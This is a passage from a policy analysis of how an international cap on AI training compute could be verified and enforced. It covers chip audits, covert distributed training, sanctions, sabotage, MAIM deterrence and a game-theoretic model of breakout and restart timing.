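One approach resembles a financial audit. The data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run a sample of the work to check the log. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This is harder when the cap is low. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can do about 1e26 operations in a month, so a run of 1e24 FLOP would use only 1% of that. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the month's work to rule out such a run, and more than 99.9%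 to enforce MIRI's lower limit on further training of existing models. They would also need a computer that both sides trust to re-run the work without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Other methods distinguish training from ordinary use, in which a finished model answers questions. Limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising than measuring power consumption alone, which is a poor guide when a capable state is trying to mislead inspectors. Chips exchange far more data during training than when they answer questions in text, so a connection can be fast enough for answering questions but too slow for efficient training. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. They also describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the contents of the chip's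 memory with the declared work. One version could take less than two years to design and test, and could then be fitted to existing chips.

Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart review still need years of development. Until they are ready, inspectors would need wide physical access, or states would have to switch chips off and let rivals check that they stay off. Switching chips off is the most reliable method, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it as a last resort, but it also ends the chips' legitimate use.

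### Training across many small sites

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters protects MIRI's cap less well if a developer can train one model across several such clusters. Developers normally pack chips together because the chips exchange updates constantly during training. Newer methods let separate sites exchange updates only occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore calls the assumption that the largest runs take place in big, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

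*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer training a model across separate sites. It tests a proposal from MIRI, where Rahman works. He assumes that the developer has about two years, that each site stays at or below the 16-chip limit, that the sites communicate at 100 megabits a second (thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre), and that a regulator is actively looking for them.

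The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

Here the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When these rates are high, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with better tools. At present rates, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which extends the limit to 740 days, or about two years. A successful cap would therefore make slow, small-scale cheating more worthwhile.

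| Training computation | Sites | Share of the work that counts | Equivalent ordinary run | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 2 | 80% | 1.3e24 | $1.6 million |
| 1e25 FLOP | 34 | 37% | 6.4e24 | $31 million |
| 1e26 FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1e25 | $3.8 billion |

Training is less efficient this way because copies of the model drift apart while the sites train separately. At 1e25 FLOP, the simulated developer pays about three times as much as it would for a single data centre. Limited memory at each site also forces it to train a model that is too small for the amount of computation. The fourth column therefore gives the size of a well-proportioned run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

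By these figures, breaking the cap is cheap, but gaining a decisive lead this way is expensive. The developer in the last row spends over a hundred times as much as the one in the row above and gets the equivalent of a run only about three times as large. Rahman concludes that such networks could produce models as capable as today's best, but his table does not obviously support this. Even the last row falls far short of the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. He says the adjustment for model size is too harsh in moderate cases, but even without any adjustment, the run would be only a fifth as large as Grok 4's.

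The simulation also goes well beyond what developers have done. The largest published run of its kind used 4.8e23 FLOP, less than half of MIRI's cap, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers it a robust finding that such runs can cross the proposed limits, but says the exact figures above 1e26 FLOP are very uncertain.

He favors chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, financial investigations, surprise inspections and a limit on the memory in an unregistered cluster. A registry is particularly useful here because inefficient training needs more chips, which leaves more chips unaccounted for. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic or limiting connection speeds.

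MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to the draft's definition of a cluster that parties must register. According to MIRI, this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model on the scale of today's largest and requires five times as many sites. MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician might report it. This argument is persuasive for a very large run but has little bearing on the two-site run in the table, which the memory limit does not affect and which would need hardly any staff.

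However, small operations have to run for longer, which gives the other parties more chances to find them. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, then to have a 32% chance of finding a run before it ends, the parties need a monthly chance of 32% for a one-month run, about 3% for a one-year run and 1.6% for a two-year run. In practice they need a higher monthly chance, because a discovery in the final week may leave no time to respond.

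### How much could a state hide, and for how long?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide from the United States under Plan A. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both governments act competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The project puts an 80% chance on China being able to acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at a time when the project expects the world to have many more chips than now. The project says its team members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain.

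This estimate gives a number of chips but no date of discovery. A reply in the same discussion adds that the 1.5 million figure does not allow for detection, presumably meaning detection after the secret project has begun. At the training speed assumed earlier, 1.5 million H100s could repeat the estimated computation behind Grok 4 in about ten days. If a state hid that many chips, an intelligence service that found them after three months would have done well by ordinary standards but would be too late to stop the run.

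Supporters of Plan A respond that a secret project would fall behind. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. But this relies on Plan A deliberately letting declared projects keep adding chips. Under MIRI's cap, complying states stop at 1e24 FLOP, so a secret project with the same smuggled chips would not be outpaced. A strict cap therefore needs better detection than Plan A does. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges a drawback of allowing more chips, citing the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that if the deal collapsed, states could quickly redirect all the extra chips to advancing AI.

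### When better algorithms lower the bar

All these detection odds worsen as training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of compute, in FLOP or an equivalent measure, below which a method of enforcement stops working. For satellites, it is around 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site. Tracking new chips has no such clear point, because inspectors can count chips at the factory however many a violation requires. Monitoring declared chips has no particular breaking point either, though it costs more as the number of sites grows.

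Suppose training a dangerous system takes 1e26 FLOP today, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a violator wants to finish within a month. The violator would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $3.1 billion at 2025 prices and would probably show up in satellite images. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. The estimates of past progress that Barnett collected range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction in the necessary computation every year. The table also includes the 50% yearly gain that Rahman assumes would continue under a treaty that restricts research.

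| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | 10,000 chips are enough after | 1,000 chips are enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7e25 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.3e25 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7e24 | 7 months | 13 months |

Satellites reach the limit of what they can detect when a dangerous run needs only 10,000 chips. Once 1,000 chips are enough, the run takes only 1e24 FLOP and the cap no longer forbids it. The hardware then costs about $31 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. Which of the table's cases applies matters more to detection than almost anything else, and the published estimates come nowhere near settling it. A violator willing to train for a year would reach each of these points sooner, because it would need only a twelfth as many chips as for a one-month run.

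The parties could lower the cap each year to keep the same safety margin. With threefold yearly progress, a cap of 1e24 would have to fall to about 3.7e22 after three years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could complete such a run in about ten weeks, so the parties would also have to start monitoring much smaller clusters. If progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous system, Barnett writes, enforcement based on computation would probably become infeasible. The critic Milton Mueller already regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" that nobody could govern without controlling computing in general, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That seems premature while most of the world's AI computing power sits in a few large data centres, but it would be accurate if a single consumer card were enough.

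This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. A cap alone might slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since researchers use large runs to test their ideas, but much of the work needs only small experiments. Inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work. However, a state that keeps rivals out of its military data centres would probably also keep them out of its classified research. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

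### Why an honest state might refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to show its rival enough to prove that it is complying, but what it shows may also help the rival attack it. If proving compliance would require the state to reveal more than it safely can, the two cannot agree, even if both would prefer to arm less. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

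Checking compliance with a training cap can expose a state's secrets. A register of data centres gives adversaries a list of targets, and inspectors who can see what the chips are doing may learn training methods, military uses or users' private data. A government that obeys the cap therefore has good reasons to keep inspectors away, and the other parties can't treat its refusal as proof of cheating.

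Advocates of verification reply that inspectors do not need to see everything. A chip could report only its general location. A secure processor could confirm that a chip is doing permitted work without revealing the details. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle do the same for a whole computation. Such proofs still take vastly more computing power than the work they check, so inspectors could apply them only to small samples. If these tools withstand attack by a determined state, that state would have to reveal less about its declared chips.

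Devices attached to declared chips would help less with the search most likely to fail, which is the search for undeclared chips on military bases. Confirming that a base has none requires someone to look inside, and the government that owns it may have missiles or codebreakers there that it would refuse to show a rival under any treaty.

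## What can other states do to one that is caught?

Finding a forbidden training run deters nobody unless the states that find it stop or punish the violator. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in *After Detection—What?* (1961), when governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests. He wrote that a government thinking of cheating will not be deterred if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. His earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), listed possible reactions: world opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might respond politically, rebuild the military position it would have had without an agreement, or go further than that.

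*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé thought merely restoring the position before the violation would do little to deter cheating. A violator that expects its rivals only to catch up may think it has nothing to lose by trying. Iklé therefore wanted the injured states to show that they would leave the violator worse off, even if that meant higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

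This is too pessimistic if the violator values the agreement. In Gan's example, a state that falls back into a contested race loses 1.5 compared with mutual restraint, even if no one punishes it. But punishment alone can't make up for poor detection. If the other parties had only a 10% chance of catching a run and responding in time, they would have to lower the violator's payoff from being caught from 1.0 to −3.8. That penalty of 4.8 is larger than the value of sole control of advanced AI, which is 4 in the example.

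### Exposure, sanctions and embargoes

The mildest response is to publish the evidence. A government can do this within days, and the main risk is revealing its intelligence sources. Even a nuclear-armed violator will believe a threat to publish, though it may not care. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short".

Other governments may also dispute the evidence. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to prove this "Yellow Rain" charge left many friendly governments distrustful of American evidence. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. Evidence of a forbidden training run would be easy to dispute, since it might be a gap in a computer log or a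 photograph of a warehouse with too much cooling equipment.

Governments can announce trade and financial sanctions almost as quickly, but the damage takes months or years to build up. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to the main limits on it in 2015. A thousand H100s can reach 1e24 FLOP in 29 days, so sanctions would mostly punish a state for a run that had already finished.

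Sanctions against a large economy also hurt the states that impose them. Iklé expected an injured country to hesitate to punish a completed violation if doing so put more promising long-term policies at risk. Sanctions carry less risk of war than an attack does, so a state can credibly threaten a nuclear power with them. But Iklé thought they would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and a government attempting a breakout is hardly cautious. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the prize for winning the AI race is so large that states will accept even a high risk of catastrophe. If that is right, they would accept sanctions too.

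An embargo on chips and chip-making machines hits AI more directly. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay from the US-based Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The suppliers would lose sales and might face embargoes in return. The threat is believable against a nuclear power because the United States already restricts what it sells to China, but those restrictions also leave it with less to withhold.

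An embargo also leaves the violator with the chips it has, and 100,000 of them would be enough to match Grok 4 in about five months. An embargo therefore works best against a state that still has to build its computing capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own draft has this problem because it leaves existing chips in use. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them.

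### Sabotage and attack

Cyber sabotage can take effect while a training run is still going if the attackers have prepared access in advance. In the widely debated paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that intruders could corrupt the training data or the model itself, make chips fail more often, or disrupt the cooling and power. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the operators might blame the damage on bad luck.

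A cyberattack on the training run has a fairly low direct cost, and nuclear powers already hack each other. The threat of one is harder to use for deterrence, because a government can't demonstrate what it could do without showing its rival which weaknesses to fix. The effect may also be modest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. It also notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage disabled 11% of the chips throughout a five-month training run and the rest kept working, the run would finish about 18 days late. To make the run take a year, saboteurs would have to keep about 60% of the chips disabled throughout.

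Missiles could do far more damage within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. If an attack destroyed 99% of a violator's 100,000 chips, the remaining thousand would need about 40 years to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's, though they could still exceed MIRI's cap. So physical attack is the surest way to stop a breakout, but it would not reliably stop a small breach.

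An attack could start a war, which makes the threat hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, also doubts that such attacks are feasible, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A treaty that gathers chips into declared facilities would shorten the list of targets, but a strike on even one would still hit the territory of a state that could respond with nuclear weapons.

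### The ladder in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft sets out a procedure for these responses. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military force.

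The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the first explanation. Scher and colleagues halved this to five days, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting alone. They say that even five days may be too long. With five days for the explanation and one for access, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 2e25 operations, 20 times the limit, and any time the Council spends deliberating would add to that. A site with 1,000 would get about a fifth of the way to the limit in the same six days.

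The Council may also be unable to act against the states that matter most. It can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, and the article on inspections does not exclude a suspected member from the decision. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

A party may take Protective Actions without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the draft's main prohibitions, or is about to. It may then sabotage the project, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The attacking state must publicly name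 its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for regime change. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

The other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. The promise also binds the target if it is a party, but a nuclear power whose data centre has just been bombed would probably ignore it. The clause could do more to restrain bystanders, which would give the attacker less reason to fear sanctions from its trading partners.

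Scher and colleagues also invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may require a state to act first. That would be controversial, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one. Their precedents include sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

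### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would make such threats even without an agreement. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower knew that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

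Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, start from the threat that one state's superintelligence would pose to its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals would also be in danger if that state lost control of its superintelligence. Because their survival is at stake in both cases, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to prefer the risks of sabotage to the risks of waiting.

To respond, rivals must learn of the project early. Frontier training uses enormous data centres, and intelligence agencies can break into developers' phones and messaging systems. Rivals can then take increasingly severe actions, a sequence strategists call an escalation ladder. These start with espionage and progress to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. The most severe are attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

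The project must also be hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Its owner would struggle to add many more chips later, and would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

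If all this holds, a government has little reason to start a project it expects others to disable. Most steps on the escalation ladder deter by denial, while the threats against other targets deter by punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make that position more stable, they want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable.

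### Would the threat work?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who both work on AI policy, ask at which step a rival should attack. A developer could keep making slightly larger or more capable systems without ever giving rivals an obvious reason to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a clear trigger, which they call an intelligence recursion: a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin, because the step from automated research to a decisive advantage might be too quick to interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this step takes months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have not said exactly how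 destructive a cyberattack on US infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. This comparison is not very reassuring, because attacking a foreign power grid is plainly hostile, whereas AI companies move towards the supposed trigger through their ordinary work.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a violator could hide data centres, spread training across many sites, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in facilities that are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would take money and time away from research, and a state that fortified them while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Rahman's simulation gives some support to both sides. Dispersing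 training was a poor way to gain a decisive lead, but a rival would struggle to bomb the 4,706 sites in his largest example.

In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, but it suggests that a state racing for its survival would accept the delays, so its rivals would have to threaten targets beyond AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether, because it makes racing less attractive and steers states away from the most dangerous methods. This is more modest than the original claim that states "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". On the newer view, the value of sabotage also depends on what the other states do with the extra time, such as restarting their own training.

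The threatened state could make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also worry about attacks launched by mistake, because each side would watch the other's research anxiously without knowing when it had become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible errors. A state may miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or it may mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly.

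Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but blame the race to superintelligence itself. They regard a bid for total dominance as comparable to an act of war, and sabotaging it as self-defence. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give both sides chances to stop. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes an unrestrained race as safer, but it does not show that a government would order an attack on a nuclear power.

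Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own facilities so that an attack would gain little. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient to deter conflict. Such measures might calm a competition with no cap on training, but they would make a cap harder to verify, since hidden and dispersed data centres are the hardest to inspect.

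Rivals may also fail to see the danger, or see it and do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now treat training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, that many analysts already understand the stakes, and that ideas about acceptable conduct can change. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. But leaders will not risk a war unless they share the analysts' alarm, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the AI competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage.

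Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. These are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the steps influence each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Even so, 25% is well below the 32% needed in Gan's example.

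### What an agreed limit adds

A cap would remove some of these obstacles. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. States must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, rivals must be able to monitor it, and everyone must know where it is. A limit of 1e24 FLOP in a published treaty tells states where the line is far more clearly than the phrase "destabilizing AI projects" does. Inspections and chip counts help with monitoring. To meet the first condition, the limit must stay below the compute needed to train a dangerous system, which falls as algorithms improve.

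The treaty also avoids a circular problem that MIRI finds in MAIM. Under MAIM, states are supposed to gain access to each other's data centres by threatening sabotage, but they need that access to know when sabotage is justified. Under the treaty, states grant access when they join. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a path towards enforceable agreements, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium without enforcement because they expect states to break it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore agree with MIRI that a halt needs both inspection and a credible threat, although they disagree about how much AI development to halt.

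A low limit also gives the other parties more time. Under MIRI's cap they could act when a state trained a model smaller than several already in use, whereas under MAIM they might not act until AI systems were already running the research. But a run just over the limit looks too trivial to justify a war, and the legal ground for force is also weakest there. MIRI's draft permits Protective Actions only against activities "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence, and requires those actions to be necessary and proportionate. The accuser would have to show the run's purpose as well as its size, which brings back much of the uncertainty that a FLOP limit was supposed to avoid.

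A patient violator could train slightly above the limit, wait for the reaction, and then go further. Each run would be too small to fight over, and each time other states failed to respond, the limit would become less credible. Roberts warns that there may be no coalition willing to punish cheating that puts few states at risk.

The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on responses that match the size of the breach. For a run just over the limit, they might shut down the cluster and confiscate its chips, which the Council in MIRI's draft can order in some form. They could reserve force for a run many times larger, or for a state that expels inspectors from a major data centre and refuses to let them back. Expulsion would be easier to prove than a FLOP count and harder to explain away as an accident. It would also come at the start of an open breakout, while the other parties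 still had time to act. A secret run would give no such warning, so the other parties would have to settle disputes over the evidence while the training continued.

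## Can the other parties restart their own programmes in time?

The other parties could respond to a violation by resuming the training they stopped under the cap, rather than by attacking the violator. A restart takes place on a state's own territory, so it is much less likely to start a war than sabotage or a missile strike, and each party can order one without asking a coalition. But if the violator gets far enough ahead before the other parties notice and restart, they may never catch up.

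Gan, whose payoff values the earlier examples used, has calculated how much time the other parties would have to restart. In his model, a leading state and a following state have both stopped improving their AI systems. The follower then secretly resumes, while the leader keeps waiting because it doesn't know. To stay ahead, the leader must find out and restart within the time the follower takes to catch up.

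### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own researchers advance at a speed a, and it also learns from the leader, for example by reading published work, stealing secrets or training its models on the leader's output. Gan calls this learning diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap every month. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after this many months:

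$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta} \qquad\text{where}\qquad u = \frac{\delta G}{a}$$

The term u is the ratio of what the follower is learning from the leader to what it is learning from its own research at the moment of the halt. When u is 4, the follower is learning four times as much from the leader.

A halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower six months behind would catch up in six months if it relied entirely on its own research and kept a steady speed. If u is 3.9, it would need 12 months.

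Both figures, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post of August 2026. The project's forecasters estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. They reason that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and training on the output of American models. The estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and the forecasters worked out the post's proposals in about a week.

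Gan calculates that for the follower to need 12 months, diffusion must supply 94% of its progress if the lead is four months, or 58% if the lead is eight. In his main example, the lead is six months, δ is 10.6% a month and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. The formula then gives about 16 months, but his full simulation gives 12 because the follower keeps adding chips and its AI speeds up its own research.

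In this example, the outcome depends almost entirely on when the leader restarts. If it restarts while still ahead, it can stay ahead fairly easily. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research would move at only 13% of the leader's full speed, and the leader could match that pace by spending less than 1% of its computing power on research.

### Is a restart better than waiting?

A violator has to believe that the other party would really restart. Once the leader discovers the breakout, it can join a contested race, worth R, or keep waiting, worth S. Gan shows that R is larger than S when

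$$(1-p_2)\,\chi Z \;>\; (c-d) + (p_2-p_1)\,Y$$

The left side is the state's gain from restarting, which is its share χ of the control Z that advanced AI confers, multiplied by the chance that the race doesn't end in catastrophe. The right side is the state's loss from restarting. It loses c through development and d through waiting, and racing endangers its survival, which it values at Y, by raising the risk of catastrophe from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>.

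With the values given earlier, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the leader restarts. The margin is not large. The leader would do better to wait if the risk of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, with nothing else changed.

### How much monitoring does the threat need?

Gan assumes that evidence of a secret programme turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is

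$$1-e^{-mw}$$

The earlier condition for deterrence, a chance of at least (T − C)/(T − R), then becomes a condition on the rate:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\xi}{w} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \xi = \ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}$$

In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors must take at most 31 months on average to find a secret programme. A search this slow can deter a breakout only because the required chance of detection is just 32%, which leaves the breakout a 68% chance of success.

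More monitoring would improve those odds, but a state gains only 1.5 from the agreement (the difference between C and R) and will refuse any inspection system that costs it more than that. Gan sets each state's cost at 27 times m, so the two states will accept at most 0.056 findings a month. Even if they spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would still succeed about 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would cost each state 5.2, more than three times its gain. A voluntary agreement of this kind can therefore make a breakout not worth the risk, but it can't make one likely to fail.

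The cost limit also sets a minimum length for the window. If the states will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, to deter a breakout.

### Chips accumulate while everyone waits

The 12-month window shrinks as the pause goes on. A cap on training leaves companies free to buy chips for serving customers, and Gan assumes that the stock doubles every six months throughout the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, so it doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after a year is as far behind as it was on the first day, but it has four times as many chips and does research twice as fast. The leader's stock has grown too, but the extra chips don't help the leader until it knows that it needs them.

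| Month of the pause when the breakout starts | Time until the follower catches up | Longest average search that still deters | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

An uncontrolled race is worth 1.0 to each state, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the inspections. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. More monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but neither state would pay for it. Plan A would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

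A treaty with a fixed inspection standard would become inadequate sooner. Inspectors who reliably find a secret programme within ten months are fast enough on the treaty's first day, but by month 12 they would report it more than a month after the follower had taken the lead. Negotiators could include a standard that tightens every year, or set an earlier date for both sides to resume.

How long the agreement lasts in the example depends heavily on a few inputs:

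| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

In the second row, by month 31.8 a breakout could no longer succeed before the 36-month pause ends and both sides resume. The third row is more worrying because nobody knows what such monitoring would cost.

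Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Two months is a short time to reach a political decision, take chips away from paying customers and reassemble a research team, and any locks on the chips would make restarting take longer. A state could keep a team and a plan ready, but inspectors would find it hard to tell whether the team was there to respond to a breakout or to start one.

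Matched safety research makes restraint more valuable, so a window of 5.4 months is enough, instead of 6.9. Checking that both sides do the research raises the cost of monitoring, but Gan finds that the agreement still lasts longer if the increase is less than 27%.

### Rivals of similar strength

The follower in the example depends on the leader for most of its progress. A follower that is also six months behind but does more of its own research catches up sooner and benefits more from extra chips.

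| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | It never holds |
| None, with as many chips as the leader | 4.4 months | It never holds |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two states could at least begin an agreement.

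If the parties are exactly equal, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can hold. If it takes 12 months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. The leader can cheat as well, and the main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If the leader's breakout also gets faster as its chips accumulate, and 12 months of progress is decisive, the agreement again ends at month 12.4.

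Plan A would deliberately narrow the United States' lead over China. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the United States' share of the world's computing power at 80% before the deal and 35% in 2040, and China's at 8% and 20%. Plan A also makes AI research public, so that China catches up on algorithms. These terms may persuade China to sign, but they shrink the lead that gives the United States time to respond. By Gan's formula, if a follower has half the leader's chips and nothing to copy, an agreement is possible only if the follower starts at least 7.3 months behind.

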